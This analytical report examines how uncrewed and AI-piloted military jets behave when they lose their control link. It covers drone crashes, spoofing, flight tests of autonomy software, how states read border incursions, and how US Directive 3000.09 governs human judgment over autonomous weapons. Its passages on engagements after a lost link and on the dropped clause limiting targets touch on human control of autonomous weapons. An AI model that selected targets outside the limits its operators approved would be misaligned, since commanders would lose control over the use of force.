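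Little about the cause of the crash is certain. TWZ called the reports of the lost-link code unconfirmed. A later CNN analysis of flight data, relayed in Ynet's *High-end $240 million US drone crashes off Hormuz; circumstances under review* (2026), found the lost-link code and the emergency code about 70 minutes apart. The Navy acknowledged the crash in a list of accidents, as described in The Aviationist's *U.S. Navy Confirms MQ-4C Triton Crash* (2026), but withheld the location. Breaking Defense's *Navy MQ-4C Triton suffers Class A mishap* reported that it was unclear whether enemy fire or a mechanical problem caused the crash.

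Joe Buccino, a former spokesman for US Central Command, suggested that the link had failed, according to Lenta.ru's *В США объяснили потерю разведчика MQ-4C Triton над Персидским заливом* (2026). He argued against spoofing, saying a spoofed Triton would have turned round and landed at a set point. But as with the RQ-170, a drone with the wrong position might not find that point. A lost link also doesn't explain the descent, since a Triton should be able to keep flying without one. If CNN's timing is right, the drone flew for more than an hour after losing contact, covering about 650 km at 300 knots. Either a second fault developed in that time, or a single fault cut the link first and brought down the aircraft later.

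The transponder signalled to everyone with a receiver, presumably including Iran, that nobody was controlling the drone. A combat jet trying to stay hidden would normally have its transponder off. Even if the jet switched it on after losing contact, a suspicious neighbour might think the signal was a trick.

In another accident, a working link let the crew influence where a failing aircraft came down. White (2026) reported in *US destroyed a lost Reaper drone after hard landing in Middle East* that a Reaper lost engine power over the Middle East in August 2025, and that its crew flew it remotely for nearly ten minutes before making a forced landing. Portal Obronny's *USA zniszczyły drona MQ-9 Reaper* adds that a damaged wire had probably shut down the fuel system, and that US forces removed the sensitive equipment and destroyed the rest on site. When an aircraft is out of contact, where it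 comes down depends on its onboard software or on chance.

### How far a jet would get

The drones in most of these cases were slow. A Reaper cruises at about 200 knots, and the Fire Scout needed at least 20 minutes to cover 37 km. A jet at 450 knots flies at about 231 metres a second, so everyone has less time to react.

| Distance to the border | Reaper at 200 knots | Jet at 450 knots |
|---|---|---|
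| 20 km | 3.2 minutes | 1.4 minutes |
| 50 km | 8.1 minutes | 3.6 minutes |
| 100 km | 16.2 minutes | 7.2 minutes |

The Navy may have needed half an hour to regain control of the Fire Scout. A jet flying in a straight line for that long would have covered about 417 km, far enough to go from southern Maryland past Washington to a point two states away.

The remedy that worked in 2009 also becomes much harder. A fighter chasing a stray aircraft from behind needs a time of

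t = D / (v_f − v_s),

where D is the distance between them at the start, and v_f and v_s are the speeds of the fighter and the stray. Suppose the fighter starts 150 km behind and flies at 600 knots. It would catch a Reaper in about 12 minutes, and the Reaper would have flown 75 km by then. Catching a jet at 450 knots would take it about 32 minutes, during which the jet would fly 450 km. At 900 knots the fighter could do it in about 11 minutes, but the jet would still cover 150 km.

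A long-range missile would shorten the chase, and a fighter already ahead of the uncrewed jet would not need to chase it. But if the jet is patrolling 50 km from a border, the only aircraft likely to stop it in time is one that is already close, as the Russian fighter apparently was. When CCA fly with a crewed fighter, that fighter is already close. The fighter's pilot would need authority to shoot down the jet within about three minutes, and could spend only part of that time trying to restore the link.

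Navigational drift takes an aircraft off course more slowly than flying the wrong route does. Inertial navigation typically drifts by one nautical mile per hour, so a jet's estimated position would be about 3.7 km off after two hours without satellite navigation. At that rate, drift alone would take 27 hours to carry the jet across a 50 km gap. This calculation is simplified, since real errors also swing back and forth over a period of about 84 minutes, and poor equipment drifts faster. But none of the investigators or analysts in the cases above blamed drift for an aircraft straying.

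Drift matters more when a patrol flies close to the line. An error of 3.7 km is almost the width of the Korean demilitarised zone. Planners can work out the smallest safe distance, M, for a jet that happens to be heading straight for the border when its link fails:

M = v × t + r + e.

Here v is the jet's speed, t is the countdown before it turns for home, r is the radius of its turn, and e is its navigation error. At 450 knots, the jet covers 13.9 km during a one-minute countdown, and a gentle turn banked at 30 degrees has a radius of about 9.5 km. Adding a navigation error of 3.7 km gives a total of about 27 km. A hard turn at three times the force of gravity would reduce the radius to about 2 km and the total to just under 20 km.

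These distances assume that the routine starts on time and that nobody is spoofing the jet. The Fire Scout's routine did not start on time, and the RQ-170 may have been spoofed. No reasonable margin would have contained the Reaper in 2009, because it kept flying.

### What AI pilots have done in flight tests

An AI pilot might cope with these failures better than a fixed routine. It could, for example, detect that its satellite position disagrees with its inertial sensors, or steer away from a border when its position is uncertain. Testers could find out by cutting the link in flight and watching what the software does. But the tests that air forces and companies have publicised mostly check whether the software can carry out a task while people supervise it.

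Shield AI supplied an AI agent that flew an F-16 in dogfighting drills and later controlled several uncrewed aircraft in flight at once, according to FlightGlobal's *Shield AI algorithm completes multi-aircraft autonomous flight*. During its dogfights in 2023, the X-62A carried human safety pilots who could switch the AI off, so the aircraft would have remained under human control if it had lost contact with the ground. The dogfights are good evidence that the AI could manoeuvre skilfully, at least in the set portions of each flight that it handled, but they don't show how a jet would behave on its own.

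The US Navy came closer to the relevant conditions on 11 December 2025, when it flew two BQM-177As, jet-powered target drones, over a test range off California under the control of Shield AI's Hivemind software, Southern Maryland News Net reported. A simulated F/A-18 fighter acted as leader and sent them commands to defend certain patrol areas. When two simulated enemy aircraft approached, the drones responded as their task required. A Navy official called it the service's first flight of a fully autonomous aircraft on a mission beyond the visual range of its remote-control operator. The operator still supervised the drones, and although they were out of sight, the published account gives no sign that anyone broke the link.

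In February 2026 a YFQ-42A, General Atomics' prototype for the CCA programme, flew with mission software called Sidekick. It carried out a ground operator's commands for more than four hours, according to *F-22 Raptor, MQ-20 drone complete manned-unmanned flight exercise* (Air Force Times, 2026). *Sidekick autonomy software guides YFQ-42A test mission for CCA program* (Oxford, 2026) specifies that there was a single operator and says that crewed fighters took part. The claim about crewed fighters is probably mistaken, because *F-22 Controls Collaborative Combat Aircraft In Flight For The First Time* (D'Urso, 2026) dates their first flights alongside these prototypes to the following summer. Neither account of the February flight mentions a test of lost-link behaviour.

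The same month, Hivemind made its first flight on the other prototype, Anduril's YFQ-44A. According to *Autonomy software flight test completed on YFQ-44A aircraft by Shield AI* (Taylor, 2026), the software had to handle mission updates in flight. The jet can receive such updates only while it is in contact.

In early October 2026, an F-22 pilot supervised a single YFQ-44A from the air, Stassis reported. The drone's software turned broad instructions into manoeuvres and simulated combat tasks. Airforce Technology's *F-22 directs YFQ-44A drone in airborne autonomy test* notes that the Air Force disclosed neither the manoeuvres nor the software. Shield AI has since said the software was Hivemind, according to Defense Daily's *Hivemind Enabled Drone Teaming for USAF CCA Last Month, Shield AI Says*. The reports describe a pilot with a working link and do not cover what the YFQ-44A would have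 done without one.

The CCA formation flight with Hivemind took place on 26 October. Shield AI did not disclose how many aircraft took part or which models, according to UA.News' *US Air Force semi-autonomous drones fly in formation for the first time*, which summarises a November Defense News account. Public accounts also leave out who supervised the flight and whether the jets could hold formation, or would scatter, if they lost contact with the supervisor. This matters because several jets turning for home together look less threatening on a neighbour's radar than several each taking a different path to regain the link.

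Testers may have studied how AI pilots behave out of contact and kept the results secret, as air forces usually do with lost-link settings. Without published results, outsiders can't check whether AI pilots behave better in that situation than the older drones did.

A YFQ-42A, a CCA prototype, crashed shortly after take-off on 6 April 2026, injuring no one. General Atomics traced the crash to an autopilot error in calculating the aircraft's weight and centre of gravity, according to Ryan's *YFQ-42A Back In Flight Test Program*. Aviation Week's *General Atomics President Explains Autopilot Fault In YFQ-42 Mishap* reports that the company had newly designed this high-performance autopilot for the prototype. The manufacturer's account does not involve a lost link but, as with the Fire Scout, an error in ordinary code came to light only in flight. General Atomics changed the software, and the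 YFQ-42A has returned to testing.

Weapons tests are also advancing. In July 2026 a YFQ-44A conducted a live-fire strike on a simulated target beyond line of sight, according to Stassis. A YFQ-42A fired an AIM-120 air-to-air missile at a digital target over the Mojave Desert, Stassis reported on 1 December in *YFQ-42A Vengeance becomes first CCA to fire air-to-air munition from internal weapons* (2026). A third design, Northrop Grumman's YFQ-48A, has made its first fully autonomous flight, according to *Northrop Grumman’s YFQ-48A CCA completes first fully autonomous flight* (Stassis, 2026). The Air Force wants 500 combat-ready aircraft by 2032.

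Showing that such jets rarely stray would take far more trials than these. Suppose an air force wants to be 95 per cent confident that a jet strays on fewer than one in a thousand lost links. If p is the highest rate it will accept and no trial ends in a stray, the number of independent trials it needs is roughly

n = 3 / p,

which comes to 3,000. Simulators could run most of them, although a simulator includes only the faults that its designers thought of, and the Navy discovered the Fire Scout's fault in a real flight. The software would also have to stay the same throughout. Shield AI expects the Air Force eventually to fly a sortie, update the software overnight and fly again the next day. If an update changes how the jet behaves without a link, the earlier trials no longer count towards the 3,000.

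## How states read and answer an uncrewed aircraft that crosses a border

If an AI-piloted jet strays across a border, the neighbouring government has to work out whether the crossing was deliberate. A probe, a deliberate intrusion to test defences or gather information, can look just like a stray on radar. Since 2019 governments have had to make this judgement about many drones and a few missiles. As far as outsiders know, none had an AI pilot. That matters less here than it did for the engineering, because an air-defence officer cannot see an intruder's software and judges it by its track and its owner's actions.

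### A stray or a probe?

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief in the light of new evidence, makes the officer's problem easier to see. If D means that the crossing was deliberate, A that it was accidental, and E is what the officer observes, then

P(D | E) = P(E | D) × P(D) / [P(E | D) × P(D) + P(E | A) × P(A)].

Suppose an aircraft flies steadily over the border and nobody answers the radio. As illustrative figures, take the probability of this behaviour as 0.8 for a deliberate intruder and 0.2 for an accidental one, since many strays wander, turn back or have an operator who calls to explain. If an officer assumes in a quiet month that 10 per cent of crossings are deliberate, the probability that this one is deliberate is (0.1 × 0.8) / (0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.2), or 31 per cent. If the officer assumes 40 per cent in a crisis, the same behaviour raises the estimate to 73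 per cent.

The 0.2 may be too low for an aircraft that has lost its link, since a lost-link routine makes it fly steadily and silently. If the officer knows this and uses 0.6 instead, the crisis figure falls from 73 to 47 per cent. An AI pilot could have the opposite effect, because a jet that manoeuvres around the fighters sent to inspect it will not look like an aircraft that nobody controls.

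Suppose the owner says that the aircraft malfunctioned. A government that didn't order the crossing says this with probability 0.9, and one that did says it with probability 0.6, because it risks little by lying. The officer's estimate of the probability that the crossing was ordered falls only from 73 per cent to 64. Silence has a larger effect. It has probability 0.1 if the government didn't order the crossing and 0.4 if it did, so it raises the estimate from 73 per cent to 91. A government with a stray aircraft should therefore explain itself quickly, but it can't expect the explanation to remove suspicion.

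A message is persuasive when a liar would be reluctant to send it. For example, the owner could reveal the jet's position and invite the neighbour to shoot it down. If every honest government would do this and only one in ten lying governments would, the officer's estimate of the chance that the owner is lying would fall from 73 to 21 per cent. But honest governments also want to protect secret software, and if only half of them would make the offer, the estimate would fall only to 35 per cent.

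The example leaves out two possibilities. An enemy may have used false navigation signals to steer the jet across the border, in which case its owner can truthfully deny sending it even though the crossing was deliberate. The owner may also send an aircraft across on purpose without intending an attack, so an officer who is sure that a drone was sent still has to judge why.

### Seven incidents

The best-known recent incidents differ widely in how soon the owner explained what had happened. In two of them, the aircraft may never have crossed a border.

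| Incident | What was known early on | What the owner said, and when | What the other state did |
|---|---|---|---|
| US RQ-4 drone near Iran, June 2019 | Type and owner, but not an agreed position | Same day: it was in international airspace | Iran shot it down; the US planned airstrikes and cancelled them |
| Indian missile in Pakistan, March 2022 | A track from India, then wreckage without a warhead | After two days: an accidental launch | Pakistan protested and asked for a joint inquiry |
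| Tu-141 drone in Zagreb, March 2022 | A Soviet-built type coming from the direction of Ukraine | Nothing: Russia and Ukraine both denied owning it | Croatia investigated and complained about allied air defence |
| US MQ-9 drone over the Black Sea, March 2023 | Type and owner | Same day, with video two days later | Russian fighters harassed it and, according to the US, hit it |
| Russian drones in Poland, September 2025 | Direction, numbers and a Russian attack on Ukraine under way | Russia denied targeting Poland | Poland and its allies shot some down and consulted in NATO |
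| Ukrainian drone in Estonia, May 2026 | A warning from Latvia and a clear radar track | Same day, with an apology | A NATO jet shot it down; Estonia repeated its advice on routes |
| Russian missiles in Poland, November 2026 | Direction at once, the type of all three after two days | After four days: a flat denial | Poland protested and sought more help from NATO |

### The missile from India

On the evening of 9 March 2022, an Indian cruise missile flew into Pakistan and came down near Mian Channu, damaging property but killing no one. Pakistan's military said it travelled 124 km through Pakistani airspace in just under four minutes. Leaders had no time to consult each other while it was in the air, so they had to decide how to respond after it had landed, when investigators could examine the wreckage.

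India said nothing in public until 11 March, a day after Pakistan's military had described the flight at a press conference. It then blamed a technical malfunction during routine maintenance. Bloomberg reported that Pakistan had prepared to fire a similar missile at India but held back because an initial assessment suggested that something was wrong. If that report is right, India's explanation probably had little effect on the decision.

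Pakistan had good reasons to suspect an accident. A government planning an attack would be unlikely to send a single missile without a warhead to a place of no military value. Relations with India were also calmer than usual, since a ceasefire in Kashmir had held for about a year. In February 2019, the two countries' air forces had bombed targets across the Line of Control. If the missile had arrived then, Pakistan would have been much more likely to assume it was an attack.

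In August 2022 India dismissed three air force officers after an inquiry found that departures from standard procedure had caused the launch. India's earlier explanation, that there had been a malfunction, was therefore incomplete and perhaps wrong. A government that explains an accident within hours will often have to correct itself later, which gives a suspicious neighbour grounds to say it lied.

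Like a missile, an AI-piloted jet that is out of contact can't be called back. But the jet might carry live weapons and stay overhead for an hour, so the neighbouring state would have to act before there was any wreckage to examine.

### A drone that nobody claimed

A day after the Indian launch, a Tu-141, a large Cold War reconnaissance drone, crashed near a student residence in Zagreb. It damaged parked cars but hurt nobody. The drone had flown over Romania and Hungary, and its ownership is still unclear, according to Defence24's *Romania battles drones. Is it doing better than Poland?* (2026). Croatian officials said they found signs that it had carried a bomb. Croatia's prime minister complained that it had flown over Hungary, another NATO member, for more than 40 minutes without anyone stopping it.

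The owner's silence had little effect here, though it looked very damaging in the worked example. Croatia did not know whether to blame Russia or Ukraine, and it had no dispute with either that a single drone could plausibly advance. Officials on a border between two rivals would usually think they knew whose aircraft had crossed.

### Two American drones

American operators controlled both the RQ-4 and the MQ-9 until other states' forces intervened. The two cases are therefore better evidence about what a government does when it loses an uncrewed aircraft than about aircraft that stray.

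Iran shot down an RQ-4, a large US Navy surveillance drone, near the Strait of Hormuz on 20 June 2019. The United States said the drone was about 34 km from the nearest Iranian coast, outside the 22 km limit of territorial airspace, while Iran said it was inside that limit. President Donald Trump said he found it hard to believe the shootdown was intentional and suggested an Iranian officer had made a mistake, but Iran's Revolutionary Guards said they had meant it as a message.

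Trump said he cancelled strikes on three Iranian sites ten minutes before they were due, after hearing that about 150 people might die. He called that disproportionate to the shooting down of an uncrewed drone. His reasoning matches that of the teams in Lin-Greenberg's wargame, none of which struck back over a lost drone. But Trump also said the strikes were ready, and another president might have let them go ahead. The United States also imposed new sanctions, and press reports described an American cyberattack on Iranian military computers.

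An Iranian general said afterwards that Iran had chosen not to fire at an American patrol aircraft flying nearby with 35 people on board. If he was telling the truth, the drone's lack of a crew made Iran more willing to shoot, as well as making the United States less willing to retaliate.

On 14 March 2023 two Russian Su-27 fighters intercepted a US MQ-9 Reaper over the Black Sea and dumped fuel on it. According to the US military, one of them then struck its propeller, and the operators had to bring the drone down in the water. Russia denied any contact and said the drone had been flying with its transponder off towards an area that Moscow had closed because of the war in Ukraine. The two countries' defence ministers spoke by telephone the next day.

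The day after that call, the Pentagon released video from the drone that showed a fighter spraying fuel and, later, a bent blade on the drone's propeller. Moscow did not change its story, but other governments could judge the footage. The Pentagon had the footage because the drone was transmitting when the fighter hit it. A jet out of contact might record similar video, but its owner would have nothing to show until somebody, possibly the neighbouring state, recovered the aircraft.

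### Poland in September 2025

On the night of 9 to 10 September 2025, during a Russian attack on Ukraine, Poland recorded 19 drone incursions. Polish and allied aircraft destroyed three or four drones, the first time anyone had shot down Russian drones over Poland, according to The Media Line's *In a First, Poland Shoots Down Russian Drones, Cites 'Reckless' Airspace Incursion*.

Governments interpreted the same night differently. As tv3.lt's *Po Rusijos dronų atakos Lenkijoje* reported, Poland called the incursion a deliberate attack, Russia said there was no evidence that the drones were Russian, and Trump said it might have been a mistake. Belarus, Russia's ally, blamed jamming of the drones' navigation. These governments had much of the same evidence but started from different assumptions about Russia. The worked example shows how far apart two observers' conclusions can be when only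 their starting assumptions differ.

Some analysts took the number of drones as evidence that the incursion was planned. Ukraine's air force counted 415 drones launched that night. If each had an independent one-in-a-hundred chance of straying into Poland, about four would be expected to do so, and the odds of 19 would be far below one in a million. This rules out 19 separate accidents, but a single cause could still have affected many drones, such as a jammer near the border or a mistake copied into a batch of flight plans. If a shared software fault sent several AI-piloted jets across a border, it would be similarly hard to tell whether the crossing was planned.

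Belarus also said it had exchanged information about the drones with Poland and Lithuania from 11 p.m. to 4 a.m. Such warnings are more useful than an explanation the next day, because the receiving side can check them against its own radar while the aircraft is still flying. Belarus could send them because it was tracking the drones. A government that has lost contact with a jet might have less information to share, especially if the jet is hard to detect on radar.

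Poland called for consultations under Article 4 of the NATO treaty, which any member may do when it feels threatened, and closed a strip of airspace along its eastern border to civilian flights up to an altitude of 3 km. It did not strike back at Russia. Germany doubled the number of its fighters covering Poland to four, and France sent three. The drones did little damage, and the newspaper *Rzeczpospolita* later reported that a missile from one of the defending jets had struck the worst-hit house.

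### Ukrainian strays over the Baltic states and Finland

In 2026 stray drones became almost routine on NATO's north-eastern border. Most were Ukrainian one-way attack drones bound for Russian ports and refineries near the Gulf of Finland. They follow stored routes, so these incidents show how states respond to a navigation failure but provide no evidence about software that picks its own path.

In March, a Ukrainian drone crashed in Finland with an unexploded warhead, the country's first such case. The prime minister saw no sign of a direct military threat, according to Ta Nea's *Συναγερμός σε Εσθονία και Λετονία* (2026), but the air force began sending up fighters when Ukrainian attacks nearby looked large.

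On 19 May a Romanian F-16 on NATO duty shot down a drone over Estonia. Latvia had passed on a warning, and Estonia's defence minister, Hanno Pevkur, said his side decided to fire because of the drone's trajectory (LatestLY, *Romanian F-16 Fighter Jet Shoots Down What's Believed To Have Been a*, 2026). Ukraine's defence minister apologised by telephone the same day (Pala and Bir, *NATO confirms Romanian fighter jet shot down drone over Estonian airspace*, 2026). Kyiv also accused Moscow of redirecting Ukrainian drones into NATO territory (Fornusek, *NATO jet downs suspected stray Ukrainian drone over Estonia*).

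The apology worked well, but Estonia already thought a hostile crossing very unlikely, because it supports Ukraine and had no reason to fear an attack from it. Estonia did need to know whether Ukraine was using Estonian airspace as a short cut, which Moscow claims and Ukraine denied.

By late November Estonia had counted 39 Ukrainian drones in its airspace on 12 days, and six had crashed there. Martin Herem, by then defence minister, gave his reasons for believing Kyiv in ERR News' *Over 30 Ukrainian drones breached Estonia's airspace in 2026* (2026). Ukraine had sent thousands of drones against targets near Estonia, so 39 was a small share, and most had stayed only a few minutes. If the total was 4,000, about 1 per cent strayed, which settings errors and Russian interference could easily explain.

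Herem's reasoning is sound for the drones as a group but weaker for any one of them. If 38 of the 39 were strays and one was a deliberate overflight, a minister who called them all accidents would be right about 97 per cent of them but would miss the deliberate one. Herem acknowledged that nobody could explain why a drone on 11 November had flown through Lithuania and Latvia before reaching Estonia. He also said that Estonian radars detect objects below 100 metres only intermittently. An air force flying a handful of AI-piloted patrols would have no record of thousands of flights to cite as evidence that a crossing was accidental.

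Harmless drones also had political consequences. Latvia's prime minister, Evika Siliņa, sacked her defence minister over the handling of stray drones, then resigned after losing her majority (ETV Bharat, *NATO Jet Shoots Down Stray Ukrainian Drone In Estonia*, 2026). Leaders who saw this may find it harder to wait for an explanation next time. In June a French jet shot down a drone over Latvia (Sytas and Laizans, *French jet on NATO mission shoots down drone in Latvian airspace*, 2026). An Italian jet shot one down over Lithuania in September, though Italy's defence minister thought that drone had most probably come from Russia (Sytas and Laizans, *Italian NATO jet downs drone in Lithuania*, 2026).

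### Romania starts to shoot

Romania's experience in 2026 shows how a government can become less tolerant of repeated drone intrusions. Debris from Russian drones attacking Ukrainian ports on the Danube had been falling on Romanian soil since 2023. The intrusions became more serious in the spring of 2026, and on 29 May a Geran-2 attack drone hit a block of flats in Galați and injured two people. Romanian F-16s were already in the air but had lost track of the drone. Defence24 reports that Romania took a more aggressive approach after that night.

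On 24 July a Romanian F-16 shot down a drone over Romania. Radar detected the drone at 9.39 a.m., and the F-16 fired at 11.02, when the drone was over uninhabited land (Erkul Dayanç, 2026, *Romanian F-16 downs drone after airspace breach, president says*). The crews spent most of those 83 minutes following it and waiting for a safe place to fire. An intruding jet flying at 450 knots would cover about 1,150 km in that time and would have left Romania long before the F-16 fired.

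Romanian forces waited less over water. On 17 October, two suspected Geran-4 drones, which are jet-powered, entered from the Black Sea. F-16s already patrolling the border shot down both within four minutes, the first after only about two minutes in Romanian airspace, as *Romanian F-16s Shoot Down Russian Drones Inside Romanian Airspace* (Greet, 2026) also reported. This is the most worrying of Romania's cases for an AI-piloted jet, because Romania had no time to ask Moscow about the drones and, after months of intrusions, saw no need to. A jet that strayed into such a sector by accident would probably meet the same response.

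### Poland in November 2026

On 20 November three objects came down in south-eastern Poland during a heavy Russian attack on Ukraine. Ministers first described them as two missiles and probably a drone, according to The Moscow Times' *Poland Condemns Russian 'Provocation' After 3 Airspace Violations* (2026). Two days later Poland confirmed that all three were Kh-101 cruise missiles.

Before that confirmation, Prime Minister Donald Tusk said on the first day that the incident looked like a deliberate provocation, and openly disagreed with Trump, who had called earlier Russian intrusions accidental, according to Dnews' *Τουσκ*. Polish ministers pointed to the timing. European troops were exercising in the region that day for a possible postwar mission in Ukraine, and one missile landed about 75 km from them, according to HeadTopics' *Russian Kh-101 Missile Crashes in Poland Near Ukrainian Border*.

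The coincidence makes a deliberate act more likely, but Russia also fired more than 110 missiles at Ukraine that night, so there were more chances for an accident. The wreckage showed who had made the missiles but could not show why they had crossed the border. Prosecutors said a plant near Moscow had produced all three in the last quarter of 2026, according to Defence24's *A Russian drone over Poland* (2026).

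*Russia denies its missiles hit Poland* (Notes from Poland, 2026) reported that on 24 November Russia denied the missiles were its own and accused Poland of stirring up hostility. If the crossing was an accident, the denial lost Russia any benefit it could have gained by admitting that. A government that has denied owning identifiable missiles will also struggle to be believed when it reports a real malfunction.

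Late on 23 November a Russian drone entered Poland from Ukraine. The operational commander authorised his forces to shoot it down, but held fire when it turned east because falling debris might have hurt people on the ground. Defence24 reports that, according to an unofficial Ukrainian tracking channel, the drone stayed for about eight minutes. Turning back probably saved the drone, and a lost-link routine that quickly turns a jet for home might save the jet too. Warsaw still accused Moscow the next day of sending a reconnaissance drone on purpose, according to UNN's *Poland sent Russia a "strongly worded note"* (2026).

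### How much the restraint proves

None of the seven incidents in the table led to a war, which is evidence against the idea that any armed or unexplained intruder will set off a chain of retaliation. Governments repeatedly chose responses between ignoring an intruder and attacking its owner, such as summoning an ambassador or moving fighters closer to the border. Poland responded this way even when it was convinced that Russia had acted deliberately.

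States often hold fire for safety reasons. Herem explained that Estonia avoids firing towards Russia, and Russia towards Estonia, because shots that miss land on the other side of the border. Polish and Romanian forces worried about debris falling on people. That caution would not protect a jet over open sea or empty mountains, and many contested borders run through such places.

Seven cases are also very few. If each case independently had a chance p of leading to war, the chance of seeing no war in n cases would be (1 − p)ⁿ. Even if p were 35 per cent, seven cases in a row would pass without war about one time in 20. The real chance of war is surely much lower, but the seven cases alone can't establish that. Estonia's 39 drones can't be counted as 39 independent cases, because they arrived on 12 days, mostly for the same reason and from the same friendly country.

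The most serious near misses may also go unreported. On 20 August 2026 Romania sent two F-16s to fire on an explosive sea drone drifting beside a gas platform in the Black Sea, outside Romanian territorial waters. Former defence minister Radu Miruță later said on a podcast that a Russian notice closing the area to flights had arrived shortly after he gave the order, according to Fakti.bg's *Romania Came Close to a Military Clash with Russia*. Russia did not react. This is one politician's account of his own decision, and the drone was a boat rather than an aircraft, but without the podcast outsiders might never have learned of the notice.

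Drone intrusions that led to fighting tend to be recorded as part of a wider conflict. In the early hours of 10 February 2018, an Iranian drone flew into Israel from Syria, and an Israeli helicopter shot it down. Israel then bombed the drone's control vehicle in Syria. Syrian air defences shot down one of the attacking F-16s, and Israel responded by striking about a dozen Syrian and Iranian targets, all within a few hours. Writers usually treat this as an episode in the conflict between Israel and Iran, and Israel never thought the drone was a stray, so a search for "stray drone incidents" would miss it.

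States also retaliate in milder ways. In December 2022 five North Korean drones crossed one of the world's most heavily armed borders into South Korea, and one reached the edge of the no-fly zone around the president's office in Seoul. South Korea fired at them without success and sent its own drones into the North in response the same day. No wider clash followed, but the United Nations Command later found that both sides had broken the armistice.

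States would find restraint harder if an incursion killed people, which none of the seven incidents did. In November 2022, a missile killed two people in the Polish village of Przewodów. NATO and Poland concluded within a day that it was probably a stray Ukrainian air-defence missile, so they had no enemy to retaliate against. The pressure to respond would have been much greater if the evidence had pointed to Russia.

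Most of the European incursions, too, were by-products of a war between two other states. Russia was busy in Ukraine, and NATO governments were trying to stay out of the fighting. If an AI-piloted jet crossed the border between two rivals already in a crisis, such as India and Pakistan in early 2019, each would already be watching for the other to strike first. The recent cases include no such incident with an armed uncrewed jet, so they do not show whether states would respond to one with restraint.

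## What military doctrine requires of human supervision

When governments promise to keep people in charge of uncrewed jets, they usually mean that people will decide when the jets fire. The best-known rules are American and deal almost entirely with the use of force. The Pentagon issued them in November 2012 as Directive 3000.09 and replaced them with a new version in January 2023. The versions differ on what an armed drone may do after losing contact, so readers of the older one may rely on a rule that no longer exists.

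A directive binds the department's own staff, including commanders and weapons developers, but it is not a law, and the department can rewrite it or waive parts of it. This one does not apply to the CIA, which, as Human Rights Watch points out, has been actively involved in using armed drones. Joint doctrine, the armed forces' shared guidance on how to fight, gives US commanders more discretion. They must follow it unless they judge that exceptional circumstances require otherwise, while a spokesperson's assurance to a journalist is not binding on anyone.

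### Human judgment without a human in the loop

The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012) required autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to be designed to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The 2023 version keeps that phrase. Neither version explains what level is appropriate, and Human Rights Watch complains that neither specifies who decides.

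Neither version requires a "human in the loop", someone who approves each attack before it happens, though people often read the phrase that way. Both allow for autonomous weapon systems, which by definition attack without that approval, and explain how developers can get one authorised. A commander can exercise judgment by deciding where, when and why to launch a weapon, and leave the rest to its software.

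The Pentagon may have avoided a general rule that a person must approve every shot because it would have outlawed weapons already in service or needed a long list of exceptions. Some homing missiles lock on to a target only after launch, when nobody can approve it. The directive counts them as semi-autonomous if crews use tactics that make it likely that only the chosen target is in the missile's view. A ship under attack from a salvo of missiles may have only seconds to respond, so its defences may need to fire on their own. The 2023 version of the directive also states that minimising failures does not mean "never engaging targets".

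An officer sending a jet on patrol could therefore satisfy the requirement before take-off by approving the targets, the area and the hours. The directive also requires controls that show operators the weapon's status and give them clear ways to switch its functions on and off. These controls are useful only while the communications link works, and the directive does not require an unbroken link.

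### What the 2023 version changed

The main differences that matter for an uncrewed jet are as follows.

| Subject | 2012 version | 2023 version |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on an engagement | Time | Time, area and other operational constraints |
| Choosing new targets after losing contact | Semi-autonomous weapons on uncrewed platforms must not do it | No specific clause |
| Approval of a "specific target group" | Term left undefined | A whole class or model of target does not count |
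| Changes to an approved autonomous weapon | New tests | New tests, and a new senior review if the changes are substantial |
| Waiver for urgent military need | Cannot cover the legal review | No such exception, though a separate paragraph still requires a legal review |

The 2012 version of the US Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, "Autonomy in Weapon Systems", required a weapon to complete an engagement (an attack on a target) within the time its commander intended. If it could not, it had to stop or get an operator's input before continuing. The 2023 version also requires the weapon to complete the engagement within the intended geographic area. A jet that has lost contact cannot get an operator's input, so it must stop the engagement if it cannot complete it within these limits.

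Suppose a commander allows an attack for ten minutes within 50 km of a certain point. An enemy aircraft that starts at that point and flies away at 900 km/h will leave the area in three minutes and 20 seconds, and the jet must then break off the attack. It does not have to return to base, because the limits apply to the engagement, not the flight. The directive sets no figures, so a commander who intended a search lasting several hours over a whole province could set those limits instead.

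The new definition of a target group is stricter. If a pilot designates a particular flight of enemy aircraft, the jet that attacks them counts as a semi-autonomous weapon because the pilot has selected a specific group. If the pilot orders it to attack any fighter of a certain model, the software selects the targets and the weapon is autonomous. Developers therefore can't avoid the rules for autonomous weapons by having an operator approve a broad class of targets before the link fails.

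The 2023 version of the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons normally requires senior officials to approve such a weapon twice. The Pentagon's policy chief, its research chief and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must approve it before formal development. The policy chief, the acquisition chief and the vice chairman must approve it again before the armed forces put it into use. Among other things, they check that the weapon allows for human judgment, stays within the limits of time and area, and has performed reliably in realistic tests that include enemy action. They also check that engineers can reprogram it quickly enough to correct unintended behaviour. Reprogramming would help if a whole fleet shared a software fault, but it would not help a jet already flying without a link.

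Outsiders know little about how the review works in practice. Human Rights Watch quotes a Pentagon spokesperson who said in 2019 that no weapon had been required to go through it. At a briefing in January 2023, an official would not comment on individual weapons. A developer can avoid the review by establishing that a weapon is only semi-autonomous, and Pentagon guidance must require a record of that finding. If CCA developers have made such a finding, the public has not seen it.

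Frequent software updates, such as the overnight ones Shield AI expects, will make these rules harder to apply. An approved autonomous weapon needs a new senior review if its algorithms differ so substantially from the approved ones that they fall outside the approval. Because each update is compared with the version officials approved, not the previous day's, many small changes should eventually trigger a review. However, somebody has to keep track of them, and the directive does not say how large a difference counts as substantial. Smaller changes still need tests to confirm that critical safety features work as well as before.

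### What happened to the clause on lost communications

The 2012 version required semi-autonomous weapons on uncrewed platforms to be designed so that, if communications failed or degraded, they would engage only targets that an authorised person had already selected. A drone that lost contact could complete an attack on a radar station its operator had chosen, but could not then attack a second one it had found itself.

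In May 2017 the Pentagon updated titles and references in its 2012 directive, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, and left this clause unchanged. The 2023 version expressly cancels the 2012 directive, but the 2017 edition is still on the same Pentagon website as its replacement, so readers who find the clause there may think it is still in force.

The 2023 version drops the clause and contains no other requirement for what a weapon must do when it loses contact. The nearest equivalent is a rule on senior review, from which the Department of Defense exempts semi-autonomous weapons only if they have no mode in which they are meant to work autonomously. A jet designed to find and attack new targets after losing its link has such a mode, so its developers would need senior approval unless the intended use fell under a listed exemption, such as the one for defending uncrewed vehicles.

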